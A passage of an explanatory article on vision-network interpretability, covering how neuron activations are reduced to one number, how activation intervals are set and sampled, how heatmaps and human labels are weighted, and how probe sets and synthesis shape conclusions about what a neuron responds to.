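# Saliency heatmaps for images sampled from a neuron's activation intervals

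## What a neuron's activation on an image is

A neural network for images consists of many thousands of small arithmetic units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Training sets their weights, but nobody specifies what any single neuron is for. To investigate a neuron, researchers record how strongly it responds to each image in a large collection and select images whose responses fall in a chosen range. They then draw a heatmap over each selected image, a coloured overlay that marks the regions responsible for the response. Researchers commonly look only at the images with the highest responses. Sampling from several ranges, down to zero, shows more of the neuron's behaviour, but makes the heatmaps harder to read. Both approaches use one number per image, the neuron's activation value, which can be calculated in more than one way.

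In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum, called the pre-activation, through a nonlinear function. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small example with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has a pre-activation of 0.666, which is also its output. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its pre-activation is −3.018 and its output is 0. A researcher who sees an output of 0 knows only that the pre-activation was not positive, since −3.018 and −0.001 both give 0.

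In a convolutional network, a neuron applies one small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position of the previous layer's output. This produces a grid of values called the neuron's feature map. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves. One of them takes input from an earlier, cruder curve detector through a 5×5 grid of weights, whose strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. Its feature map therefore has high values wherever a curve of the right orientation appears in the image, and low values elsewhere.

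Researchers disagree over what to call a neuron. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a single feature map holds hundreds or even thousands of neurons, one for each position. *Feature Visualization* (2017) also distinguishes a neuron, at one position, from a channel, which covers all positions. Feucht and Bau note that most of the papers they teach use "neuron" for the whole channel. That sense is more useful here because a channel applies the same filter at every position, and the question is what that filter detects.

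### Tokens in a vision transformer

A vision transformer, the other main design, cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a patch token. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* explains the remaining steps for beginners. The network adds a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image, in front of the patch tokens. Each block of the network then mixes information between tokens (attention), processes each token separately, and adds the results to the block's input. This running sum is called the residual stream. In the classifiers Joseph describes, the final layer uses only the class token, which has by then gathered information from all the patches.

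A neuron in such a network is one coordinate of the token vectors at a given layer, with one value per token. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. This version's image encoder divides each image into a 14×14 grid of patches and adds a class token, so each neuron has 197 values per image. The 196 patch values can be laid over the image as a grid, much like a feature map, but the class token's value has no position in the image.

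The class token needs separate treatment because it has no location in the image. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) reports that class tokens and patch tokens have different statistical properties, and that the difference changes with depth as information moves from the patches to the class token. Some networks add more tokens without a location. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang et al., 2025) studied a version of DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels, with four extra "register" tokens. Hundreds of the components extracted in the study were active only on the registers, and those inspected responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting style or motion blur. The activations of such components can't be mapped to places in the image.

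*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) makes a map for class-token components by computing how sensitive the activation is to each patch token one layer earlier. It keeps the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of the total sensitivity. These patches mark where the influence on the activation came from, while the component itself activates on the class token.

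### Polysemantic neurons and SAE features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The standard example is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that these share no subtle common property, since images optimised to excite the unit show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. For such a neuron, a heatmap on a cat picture may be accurate but still mislead anyone who generalises from it to other images.

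One response is to stop studying neurons one at a time and first re-express the whole layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a token's vector as a combination of a few active components out of a very large stock. With h for the token's vector, the usual form is

z = S(W h), ĥ = D z,

where W is a matrix of encoder weights, S is a function that sets most entries to zero, and the columns of D are the directions from which the SAE rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original (bias terms left out). Lim and colleagues trained theirs to keep the squared difference between ĥ and h small while paying a penalty on the total size of z. It turned 768 coordinates into 49,152 components. Each entry of z is an SAE feature. It has one value per token, so researchers can record it, sample images for it and draw heatmaps for it as they would for a neuron. *SALVE* (2025), for instance,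 repeats on a vision transformer an analysis of SAE features first made on a convolutional network, with saliency maps (heatmaps of importance) that fall on a church building and on a springer spaniel.

The meaning of a zero activation depends on S. With ReLU, a feature is zero when its pre-activation is zero or negative. *SPG* (2026) instead uses TopK, which keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so a feature with a clearly positive pre-activation can still be zero if k others are larger.

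The number of components that counts as "a few" also varies. Fel and colleagues allowed 8 active components per token out of 32,000, whereas Joseph and colleagues report more than 500 per patch for SAEs on one CLIP model. Joseph and colleagues also found polysemantic features in SAEs that kept only the 64 or 128 largest values, so using SAE features instead of neurons reduces polysemanticity but doesn't eliminate it.

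### From many values to one

To rank images or sort them into ranges, a researcher has to reduce the grid of values to one number, usually the maximum, the mean or the value at one fixed position. These choices can rank the same images in opposite orders. Suppose a neuron responds to dog fur and has a 5×5 feature map. A photograph with a collie in one corner gives a value of 10 at one position and 0 at the other 24, while a photograph of a fur rug that fills the frame gives 2 everywhere. The collie photograph ranks above the rug by maximum (10 versus 2) but below it by mean (0.4 versus 2).

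| Reduction | Collie in the corner | Fur rug |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 2 |
| Centre position | 0 | 2 |
| Number of positions above zero | 1 | 25 |

By the maximum, the collie is the strong example and the rug a weak one. Every other row reverses the order.

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, describe the maximum as the feature's peak strength and the mean as its amount. Adding the standard deviation to the mean distinguishes a strong response in a few places from a weak response in many. They compared these choices on an early layer of Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, by grouping images with similar activations in that layer. The maximum grouped product-style pictures on an artificial white background with ordinary pictures that had bright areas. The mean separated the white-background pictures from the others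 but split them into three groups. The mean plus standard deviation put most of them in one group. The groups were based on all the layer's neurons together, so the experiment does not show how much the ranking for any one neuron would change.

The mean also has a weakness when values can be negative. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. When its output is averaged over all positions, the contributions cancel except at the image border, so the mean doesn't reflect the edges inside the image. The paper adds that a plain mean may be enough after ReLU, which removes the negative values. It also argues against using the centre position, because the result then depends on how much of the image that position covers, which differs between layers.

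Papers differ in which number they use. *Summit* (2019), a tool for visualising what a classifier has learned, takes the maximum of each channel. *D-Scope* (2026) does the same for SAE features in an image generator, keeping only the patch around each image's strongest token, and only if its value is positive. Lim and colleagues choose reference images by the mean over patches, but measure how active a feature is on a given image by counting the patches above a small threshold. These two measures can also rank images differently. A photograph with a value of 0.3 at all 25 positions has a lower mean than the collie (0.3 against 0.4), but a higher count (25 against 1) if 0.3 is above the threshold.

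Researchers should therefore state which reduction they used and compute the heatmap for the same number that they used to select the image. If the collie image counts as a strong example because of its maximum activation, a heatmap computed for the mean explains a different quantity.

### From activation values to a hypothesis

With the number settled, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run a collection of images, the probe set, through the network and record the neuron's activation value on each.
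2. Divide the range of values into activation intervals, each with a lower and an upper bound, by percentile or some other rule.
3. Sample images from each interval.
4. Compute a heatmap for every sampled image, whether by enlarging the feature map, by covering parts of the image or by using gradients.
5. Compare the heatmaps across intervals: which regions recur, and what the strong images have that the weak ones lack.
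6. Form a hypothesis about what the neuron responds to, precise enough to predict its activation on new images.

The probe set limits what every later step can show. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses a million ImageNet photographs and acknowledges that its pictures of a network can show only what is in that sample. Bäuerle and colleagues saw this on a small scale when a group of night images appeared in one layer with the training images as input but not with the test images.

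There is some direct evidence that comparison with low-activation images helps. Gu and colleagues gave a language model examples for an SAE feature and asked it which of two new images would activate the feature more, where guessing would score 50%. On bird photographs, with features from the DINOv3 network, the model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw only high-activation images with their activation overlays, and 73.0% when it also saw low-activation images.

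### Three questions behind one heatmap

Where a neuron fires, what in the image makes it fire, and what it contributes to the network's output are questions that can have different answers. Readers tend to infer all three at once from the neuron's heatmap.

A neuron's activation values show where on an image it fires. Lim and colleagues display this by multiplying each patch of the image by the feature's value there, so that only the active patches stay visible. The firing positions don't establish what causes the neuron to fire, because a value deep in the network depends on far more of the image than the spot it sits over. In a very deep convolutional network studied in the 2018 noise-robustness paper, the image patch belonging to a strongly active position was too coarse to show which region had excited it, so the paper used a second kind of map to find that region.

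In vision transformers, the places where a feature is active can be entirely different from the part of the image that causes the activation. Fel and colleagues found SAE features in DINOv2 that are active across the picture except on the main object. In an image of a rabbit, for example, one such feature is active on the tokens around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself. When the researchers masked different parts of the image, they found that masking the rabbit made the feature disappear from the background. They named such features "Elsewhere" concepts and warn that heatmaps of them may falsely suggest that the network relies on the background. Gu and colleagues later found one in DINOv3, where it was the patch feature with the most influence on a class-token feature they were tracing.

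A neuron's contribution to the output has to be measured separately. Fel and colleagues multiply a feature's average activation by its weight in a linear classifier, and by that measure an Elsewhere concept ranks among the top three for several classes. A more direct method is to switch the neuron off. Feucht and Bau report that removing a "snow" neuron from a scene classifier lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%. A heatmap of the neuron's own activation could not have provided that figure. In a well-known early study, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded how the class score fell. Bau (2024) observes in *Salience Maps* that individual neurons' responses to the same photographs seem unrelated to the regions on which the score depended.

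Even a correct answer to the causal question identifies only a region, not which property of that region matters. Gu and colleagues show two SAE features that fire on nearly the same images in nearly the same places, but one encodes whether a pattern is present and the other encodes how dense it is. A change in the predicted class doesn't reveal which property a feature encodes either. To find the property, they raise or lower the feature inside the network and decode the result into an image. This raised accuracy from 73.0% to 74.8% in the bird test, but lowered it by 0.7 points on ImageNet with the same network.

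### A toy neuron

Real neurons make it hard to tell a bad heatmap from a surprising neuron, since nobody knows the right answer in advance. A neuron small enough to check by hand avoids this. Let x1, x2 and x3 be the strengths, from 0 to 1, with which three parts appear in an image, and let

a = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1).

The weights are 1, 1 and 0, and the bias is −1. Either of the first two parts alone, even at full strength, brings the pre-activation only up to 0, so the neuron activates only when both are present. x3 has no effect. For example, a car detector might respond to a wheel and a window together, whatever the sky looks like. Olah and colleagues report circuits in InceptionV1 that implement this kind of AND over visual features, so the toy example is simplified but plausible.

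| Input | x1 | x2 | x3 | Pre-activation | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |

Image A activates the neuron strongly, B weakly and C not at all. C contains a fair amount of both parts and misses the threshold by 0.2, but its activation is 0, the same as for an image with neither part, which has a pre-activation of −1.

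The toy has no positions and no later layers, so only the causal question applies to it. x3 is 0.5 in all three inputs and has no effect in any of them, so a method that gives it credit for the activation is wrong. It is less clear how to divide the credit for A between x1 and x2, because neither has any effect without the other.

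## Setting activation intervals and sampling images from them

Writing down one input each with strong, weak and no activation was easy for the toy neuron. For a real neuron, a researcher has to find such images in a probe set, and must first decide which activation values count as strong and which as weak. Two researchers who divide the same activation range differently will label different images "weak", and may reach different conclusions about what the neuron does.

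*Feature Visualization* gives an early example of looking beyond the images that activate a neuron most strongly. It shows four rows of photographs for unit 492 in layer 4a of InceptionV1, labeled minimum, slightly negative, slightly positive and maximum activation. The negative rows need values from before the ReLU. "Slightly" has no number attached, so others couldn't reproduce the rows from their labels. Later work sets the interval boundaries by a rule.

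### Rules for dividing the range

The simplest rule divides the span from zero to the maximum activation into bins of equal width. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used 11 such bins for SAE features and neurons in a small language model. The team, at Anthropic, thought its earlier work had focused too much on the strongest examples. One member therefore scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, working blind and rating each interval separately for how well its examples fitted the overall hypothesis.

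Quantile intervals contain equal numbers of examples rather than having equal widths. A researcher forms deciles by sorting the examples by activation and cutting the list into ten equal parts. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, draws examples from the deciles of an SAE feature's activations, also in a language model, and adds twenty random examples on which the feature is inactive.

Boundaries can also lie at whole numbers of standard deviations from the mean, which makes intervals comparable across neurons with different activation scales. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a CLIP neuron's activation in standard deviations and labelled about 650 images by hand across its activation range.

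A clustering algorithm fits the interval boundaries to the activation values. The usual one, k-means, groups the values to minimize the sum of squared distances between each value and its group's mean. Clustered Compositional Explanations, a method by La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), divides a neuron's activations into five clusters and searches for a separate description of each. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a response to a weakness of an earlier method, which explained only a neuron's highest activations.

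Many studies use a single interval, the top fraction of the probe set. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which matches neurons with labelled regions of images, keeps the highest 0.5% of a neuron's values across all images and feature-map positions. With a 7×7 map and 50,000 images, that is 12,250 of 2.45 million values. They could come from as few as 250 images, if the neuron responds strongly at every position, or as many as 12,250, if it responds strongly at only one position in each.

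### The same neuron under each rule

In a probe set of 50,000 images, a neuron might output zero for 45,000 and activate on the other 5,000. If the positive values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the share of activating images with a value above t is e^(−t), so strong activations are much rarer than weak ones. The largest of the 5,000 values is then about 9.1 on average.

| Rule | Lowest interval | Images in it | Highest interval | Images in it |
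|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equal-width bins | 0 to 1.14 | 3,397 | 7.96 to 9.1 | 2 |
| Deciles of the activating images | 0 to 0.11 | 500 | 2.30 to 9.1 | 500 |
| Standard deviations, activating images only | 0 to 1 | 3,161 | above 4 | 92 |
| Five clusters (k-means) | 0 to 0.60 | 2,256 | 3.97 to 9.1 | 95 |
| Top 0.5% of all images | none | none | 3.00 to 9.1 | 250 |

The eight equal-width bins hold about 3,397, 1,089, 349, 112, 36, 12, 4 and 2 images, from lowest activation to highest. Each step up a bin is the same increase in activation, but two thirds of the activating images fall in the bottom bin, and the top bin has too few to show a pattern. With 11 bins, as in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the top bin would hold about one image.

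Each decile holds 500 images, but the top decile covers three quarters of the range. Half its images have values below 3.0, so a small random sample from it consists mostly of moderately strong images. Ten draws have only about a 10% chance of including any of the roughly five images above 6.8. The top decile is therefore quite different from the set of strongest images.

If the researcher computes deciles over all 50,000 images, nine of the ten contain only images with zero activation, and the last contains every image that activates the neuron. It makes more sense to treat zero as its own interval and compute quantiles over the positive values.

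The same decision changes the standard deviation. Over the activating images alone, the mean and standard deviation are both 1. Over the whole probe set, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so the strongest image is more than 20 standard deviations above the mean. About 2.4% of all images are more than three standard deviations above it, compared with 0.13% under a normal distribution. Passing that threshold is not exceptional for this neuron, because it corresponds to an activation of 1.4, which a quarter of the activating images exceed.

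K-means puts the boundaries between the five clusters at about 0.60, 1.35, 2.37 and 3.97, and the clusters hold roughly 2,260, 1,450, 825, 370 and 95 images. The intervals widen towards the top, but more slowly than the deciles do. The values in this example have no gaps, so the clusters don't correspond to separate kinds of response. K-means returns five groups for any set of values with at least five different ones.

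A researcher can get a similar compromise without clustering by cutting at the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the activating images. Here those cuts fall at 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9, and the four intervals hold 4,500, 450, 45 and 5 images. For an exponential distribution these boundaries are equally spaced, as in the first scheme, but the researcher also knows in advance how few images the top interval will have. The bottom interval holds most of the images and can be split further.

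Another drawback of equal-width bins is that their width depends on a single image, the one with the highest activation. If the probe set gained one image with an activation of 18.2, twice the old maximum, every bin would double in width and the lowest would hold about 4,490 of the activating images instead of 3,397. The deciles would barely move. Even without such an outlier, the maximum varies by chance (its standard deviation here is about 1.3) and grows with the size of the probe set. Ten times as many images would raise it to about 11.4. For comparisons between probe sets, fixing the boundaries once, as activation values, and reusing them is safer.

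### Choosing images within an interval

After setting the boundaries, the researcher chooses which images to look at. Uniform sampling gives every image in an interval the same chance of being chosen, so on average the sample has the same lopsided distribution of activations as the interval. In the lowest of the eight equal-width bins, which runs up to 1.14, half the images have activations below 0.42.

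Another way is to take the images with activations nearest to a set point, such as the centre of the bin. Bricken and colleagues also describe their intervals as the examples closest to evenly spaced fractions of the maximum. This method always gives the number of images requested, but their activations spread further from the point where that part of the range has fewer images. In the example, the ten images nearest to the centre of the lowest bin all have activations within about 0.002 of 0.57. The ten nearest to the centre of the highest bin, 8.53, extend down to about 6.2, two bins below. A figure with ten images in each row wouldn't show this difference, so the caption should give the actual activation values.

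Stratified sampling divides the interval by class label and draws from each class separately. If an interval contains 450 images of dogs and 50 of cars, ten uniform draws contain one car on average, and often none. Drawing five images from each class guarantees five cars. This method helps only when the class labels correspond to the neuron's different responses. If the minority response is to a red background that occurs in every class, stratifying by class won't help find it.

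A researcher can choose diverse images without labels by computing a description of each image, such as its activations in some layer, and picking images whose descriptions differ as much as possible. *Feature Visualization* illustrates why variety matters with unit 143 in layer 4a. A single optimised image showed two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the optimisation also rewarded differences between images, some results had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, so fur texture became the better hypothesis. Photographs broadly supported this hypothesis, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

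That example used synthetic images, and pushing them to differ could introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. With photographs, selecting for diversity picks out real but rare oddities, such as corrupted files and unusual crops. A diverse sample helps reveal what an interval contains but gives little information about how common each kind of image is. It works best next to a uniform sample, with the two clearly separated in the figure.

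### How many images are enough

If a neuron responds to a feature in a share p of an interval's images, the chance that n uniform draws all miss those images is (1 − p)^n. For p = 10% and ten draws, this is 0.9^10, or 35%. So if the neuron responds to cars in a tenth of the images, about one in three researchers who each looked at ten images would see no car. It takes 29 draws to bring the chance of a miss below 5%.

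| Share of the interval | Draws needed for a miss rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

For rare responses, the number of images to draw is close to 3 divided by the response's share of the interval. These figures assume that the interval contains many images. In the fifth equal-width bin, which has 36 images, ten draws without repeats have a 25% chance of missing all of a group of four images. In the top bins, it's easier to look at every image.

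The figures also assume that one sighting is enough. A lone car among 28 dogs looks like noise, and most people would want to see at least two before they suspected a second response. Seeing two or more with 95% probability takes 46 draws. Looking at several intervals also raises the number of draws needed. If eight large intervals each contain a 10% response and 29 images are drawn from each, the chance of missing at least one of the eight responses is 32%. Reducing that to 5% takes 48 draws from each interval.

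Estimating how many of an interval's images show dogs takes a larger sample than detecting that some do. If three of ten sampled images show dogs, a 95% confidence interval for the proportion runs from 7% to 65%. If 30 of 100 do, it runs from 21% to 40%. With ten images per interval, dogs can therefore appear to become more frequent as activation rises, but only a very large change would show up reliably.

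### Recovering the dataset's frequencies

Drawing the same number of images from every interval makes strong activations look far more common than they are. To correct for this, the researcher weights each interval's result by the number of images in the interval. Suppose dogs make up 10% of the lowest equal-width bin, 40% of the next and 90% of every bin above. The plain average over the eight bins is 74%, which greatly overstates the share of dogs in the dataset's activating images. The weighted count is 3,397 × 0.1 + 1,089 × 0.4 + 514 × 0.9, or about 1,238 of the 5,000 images that activate the neuron, so only 25% of them show dogs.

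Weighting makes the final estimate sensitive to labelling errors in the large bins. With ten draws from each bin, one image from the lowest bin represents 340 images, while one from the fifth bin represents fewer than four. A single mislabelled image in the lowest bin therefore moves the estimate by nearly seven percentage points. Drawing more images from the large bins helps, even if those images are uninteresting.

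The inactive images also belong in the calculation. If 2% of the 45,000 images with zero activation show dogs, that adds 900 dog pictures, and the neuron is inactive on 42% of all the dog pictures in the probe set. No sample from the positive intervals could reveal this. Ten images drawn from the zeros probably wouldn't either, since there is an 82% chance that none of them would show a dog.

Bricken and colleagues faced the same problem when they asked a language model to predict a feature's activations from a written explanation. For each feature, they drew half of the 60 test excerpts from across the activation intervals, because random text would rarely activate a sparse feature. They then weighted the scores to correct for over-representing these excerpts. They contrast this with an earlier procedure that mixed only the strongest examples with random ones. For a sparse feature, that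 procedure mainly tested whether the model could tell large activations from zero.

### Choosing images for human raters

Oikarinen and colleagues set out to solve a larger version of the problem posed by the dogs hidden among the zeros. They measure how well a written description, such as "lizard", fits a neuron over the whole probe set by correlating the neuron's activation on each image with a label that records whether the concept is present. The activations take little compute, but people have to supply the labels. Labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one description, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. Labelling a uniform sample would cost less, but the sample may contain no lizards, in which case the correlation can't be estimated.

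Their solution is importance sampling, which draws some images more often than others and then corrects for it. If ā is an image's activation after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and c̄ is its label treated in the same way, the correlation is the average of ā × c̄ over all images. The sampling error is smallest when the chance of drawing an image is proportional to the absolute value of ā × c̄. Since the labels aren't known beforehand, the researchers use SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to estimate them roughly. These estimates only determine which images people see. Each human label is then weighted in proportion to p/q, where p is the image's chance of being drawn under uniform sampling and q is its actual chance. For example, an image drawn forty times as often as under uniform sampling counts for a fortieth as much.

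The revised version of *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes one draw in five from the uniform distribution. This guarantees that q is at least a fifth of p, so no image's importance weight, p/q, can exceed five. Without such a floor, an image with a tiny chance of selection could be drawn by luck and dominate the estimate.

Raters also make mistakes, which matter most when a concept is rare. If 50 of 50,000 images show lizards and raters are wrong 13% of the time, the rate measured in the 2025 paper, one rater per image would label about 6,500 images as lizards incorrectly and 44 correctly. Bayes' rule can reduce these errors by combining several ratings with a prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone rates the image. With a prior of 5% and an error rate of 23%, the figure in the 2026 paper, three "yes" votes out of three make it 66%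 likely that the concept is present. Two out of three make it only 15% likely, although a majority vote would count the concept as present.

The estimated savings are large, but they are smaller in the second version of the work. The 2025 paper reports about 30 times fewer images and 5 times fewer ratings, which would cut the cost of a study from $108,000 to $720. *Beyond Top Activations* reports about 13 times fewer images and 3 times fewer ratings, which would cut the cost about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. The figures in *Beyond Top Activations* deserve more weight because its check with real raters covered ten neurons instead of five and 600 images per neuron instead of 300.

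The main study then tested five methods of describing neurons on 100 hidden neurons from each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer, with 180 images per neuron. It covered only a few models and layers, such as later ones, a limitation acknowledged in the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*. The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts and was the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations. Methods in which a language model writes a description from the strongest images did no better than simpler ones, partly because their descriptions were too specific.

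A researcher making heatmaps often has no description to test yet, so there is no text for SigLIP to match images against. Oikarinen and colleagues found that sampling in proportion to ā², the squared standardised activation, was less efficient than using SigLIP but still much better than uniform sampling. In the 50,000-image example, this rule would give 59% of the draws to the 500 strongest images and about 5% to the 45,000 zeros. An image with an activation of 9.1 would be drawn 426 times as often as under uniform sampling, and each draw would get 1/426 of the weight. The sampling probability varies continuously with activation, so the researcher doesn't need to set intervals before sampling, but can still sort the sampled images into intervals afterwards and display them in rows.

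### Near-duplicates and crops

All these calculations treat images as independent, but photographs in large collections often aren't. A probe set may contain several frames from one video, or the same product photograph in two sizes. Near-duplicates have nearly equal activations, so they tend to land in the same interval, and they distort the sample most in the small intervals at the top. If 18 of the 36 images in the fifth bin come from one video, ten draws will include about five of its frames, so the row's ten images provide only about six independent pieces of evidence for a hypothesis.

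Researchers can look for near-copies by comparing the images' activations in some layer, then keep one image from each group. They should do this before drawing the sample, because removing images afterward would leave the final row shorter than planned. If the sample is used to estimate frequencies, each image kept must be weighted by the size of its group, unless the frequencies are meant to refer to distinct scenes.

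Sampling also requires deciding whether to show whole images or crops. When the activation value is a maximum over positions, it comes from one position in the image. A crop around that position makes it easier to see what the strongly activating images share, but it hides the context. *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, a page of an interactive viewer for InceptionV1, is laid out to pair each of a neuron's ten most strongly activating images with the crop most responsible for its activation, so a reader can compare them.

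However, a crop fed back through the network is a new input. It lacks the original surroundings, and enlarging it to the network's input size changes the scale of everything in it. As a result, the activation for a picture from the top interval may drop to the middle interval or to zero. That drop can be informative because it suggests that the neuron depends on context or size. A crop labelled "strong" should either be clearly marked with the original image's activation or have its own activation recorded.

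### How the probe set shapes the result

A sample chosen by every rule above can still be misleading if all the images come from one collection. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this problem in the language model BERT by finding the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in each of several text collections. Within one collection, the top sentences for a neuron often shared a clear pattern, but in another collection, the same neuron's top sentences shared a different, equally clear pattern. Someone who used a single collection would have named the neuron confidently and been wrong about what it does elsewhere. The paper recommends repeating such analyses on several datasets.

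The result concerns top activations in text, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens with vision neurons, but the mechanism easily applies to images too. Each collection contains only some of the inputs that could activate a neuron, and the strongest examples among them may have something in common by accident. A neuron that responds to fine parallel lines would look like a zebra detector in a collection of animal photographs and like a window blind detector in a collection of interiors. Sampling from weaker intervals helps if they contain a wider mixture of images, but not if the collection has no other striped things.

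A pattern may also come mostly from the data rather than from what the network has learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the weights of their language model and training a new SAE on its activations. Some of the resulting features still responded to single words, and others to seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as computer code. The researchers could make little sense of the features that weren't single-word ones, and they concluded that training had given the activations more structure than the text alone did. Researchers can run the same control on vision networks. If the intervals of a shuffled network's neurons look as orderly as those of the trained one, the order in the pictures is weak evidence about the trained neuron.

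In practice this means sampling the same activation intervals from at least two probe sets, with boundaries set at fixed activation values rather than quantiles. Quantile boundaries would hide an important difference between the sets. If a neuron's top decile begins at 2.3 in one set and at 0.4 in another, the second set may lack whatever the neuron responds to most strongly.

### Synthesising images at a chosen activation

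When a collection has too few images in an interval, a researcher can generate more. The usual procedure starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the neuron's activation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note that the process can stop once the activation reaches a desired threshold. But countless images have the same activation, such as 3.0, and the starting noise largely determines which one the procedure produces.

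Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2019), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, treat the whole collection of such images as the object of study. If f(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, the inverse set for the bounds z1 and z2 is

{x : z1 ≤ f(x) ≤ z2}.

The set of images for an activation interval contains every possible image that puts the neuron's activation in that interval, including images nobody has photographed. No one can list the whole set, so the researchers sample from it by optimisation. They search for a group of images that all keep the activation between the two bounds and differ from one another as much as possible. A generator network, trained to turn lists of numbers into realistic pictures, produces the candidates, and the search adjusts those numbers instead of individual pixels.

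For the toy neuron from the previous section, a = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), the inverse set for activations between 0.2 and 0.3 consists of all inputs in which x1 + x2 lies between 1.2 and 1.3, with any value of x3. If the first two parts always appeared with equal strength in a probe set, as wheels and windows might in photographs of whole cars, every image sampled from this interval would have both parts at 0.60 to 0.65. The inverse set also contains an input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.2, which shows that one part can make up for the other, and inputs with x3 at 0 and at 1, which show that the third part doesn't matter. For an activation of exactly 0, the inverse set covers half of all combinations of x1 and x2.

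Sampling photographs can't provide this, because the features in photographs are correlated. *Feature Visualization* likewise argues that optimised images in general help to separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. Synthesis can also add images to the top bin of the worked example, which held two, and produce activations larger than any in the probe set.

It is harder to make such images realistic. Without constraints, optimisation tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues call such results rubbish examples. A generator suppresses the noise, but because it was trained on photographs, it may reintroduce some of the correlations that synthesis was supposed to remove. *Feature Visualization* points out that it can then be unclear which parts of the picture come from the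 neuron and which from the generator. For example, a generator that has learned that wheels come with windows may never produce one without the other. To test whether the neuron responds to the windows, the researcher can paint them out of a real photograph and record the new activation.

Synthetic images also don't show how often inputs like these occur in use, or whether they occur at all. Thirty varied images at an activation of 3.0 show only some of what can produce that value. To estimate how often such inputs occur, the researcher needs photographs sampled from the same interval, with their weights.

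## What neurons respond to at different activation levels

After sampling images from several activation intervals, a researcher can label each one by hand and see how the mix of labels changes with activation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this for a curve-detecting neuron of InceptionV1 in *Curve Detectors* (2020). Curves dominated the strong activations, while imperfect curves, edges and unrelated images became more common at weaker ones. The top images had correctly shown what this neuron detects, and the lower intervals mostly showed how well it separated curves from similar shapes.

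Other neurons change more in what they respond to. In *Multimodal Neurons*, Goh and colleagues labelled more than 1,500 images to plot how likely each kind of image was at each activation level, for CLIP neurons that respond to world regions, Donald Trump and mental health. They found that some neurons respond to distinctly different things at medium and strong activations, and that negative pre-activations are also often interpretable. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, an essay on models that handle both images and text, cites one of these neurons, which represents either Trump or LGBTQ values depending on its activation.

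A researcher can identify a meaning that appears only at negative pre-activations, but ReLU sets those values to zero before they reach the next layer. A clear pattern in an interval therefore doesn't prove that the network uses it.

Plots like these also depend on how common each label is in the probe set. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 images show birds, and a neuron's weak activation interval contains 40% of the bird images and 1% of the others. The interval holds 400 bird images and 490 other images. A bird image is forty times as likely as another image to be in the interval, yet most of the images there show no bird. Someone who looked only at the row of sampled images would probably describe the interval as a mixture.

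### Descriptions that stop fitting below the top

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) picks a word for each neuron by comparing the neuron's activations with CLIP's scores for how well each word matches each image. In practice, the method uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most. To see what this leaves out, Oikarinen and Weng took the neurons with the best descriptions from two networks, a ResNet-18 trained on scenes and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each neuron's activations.

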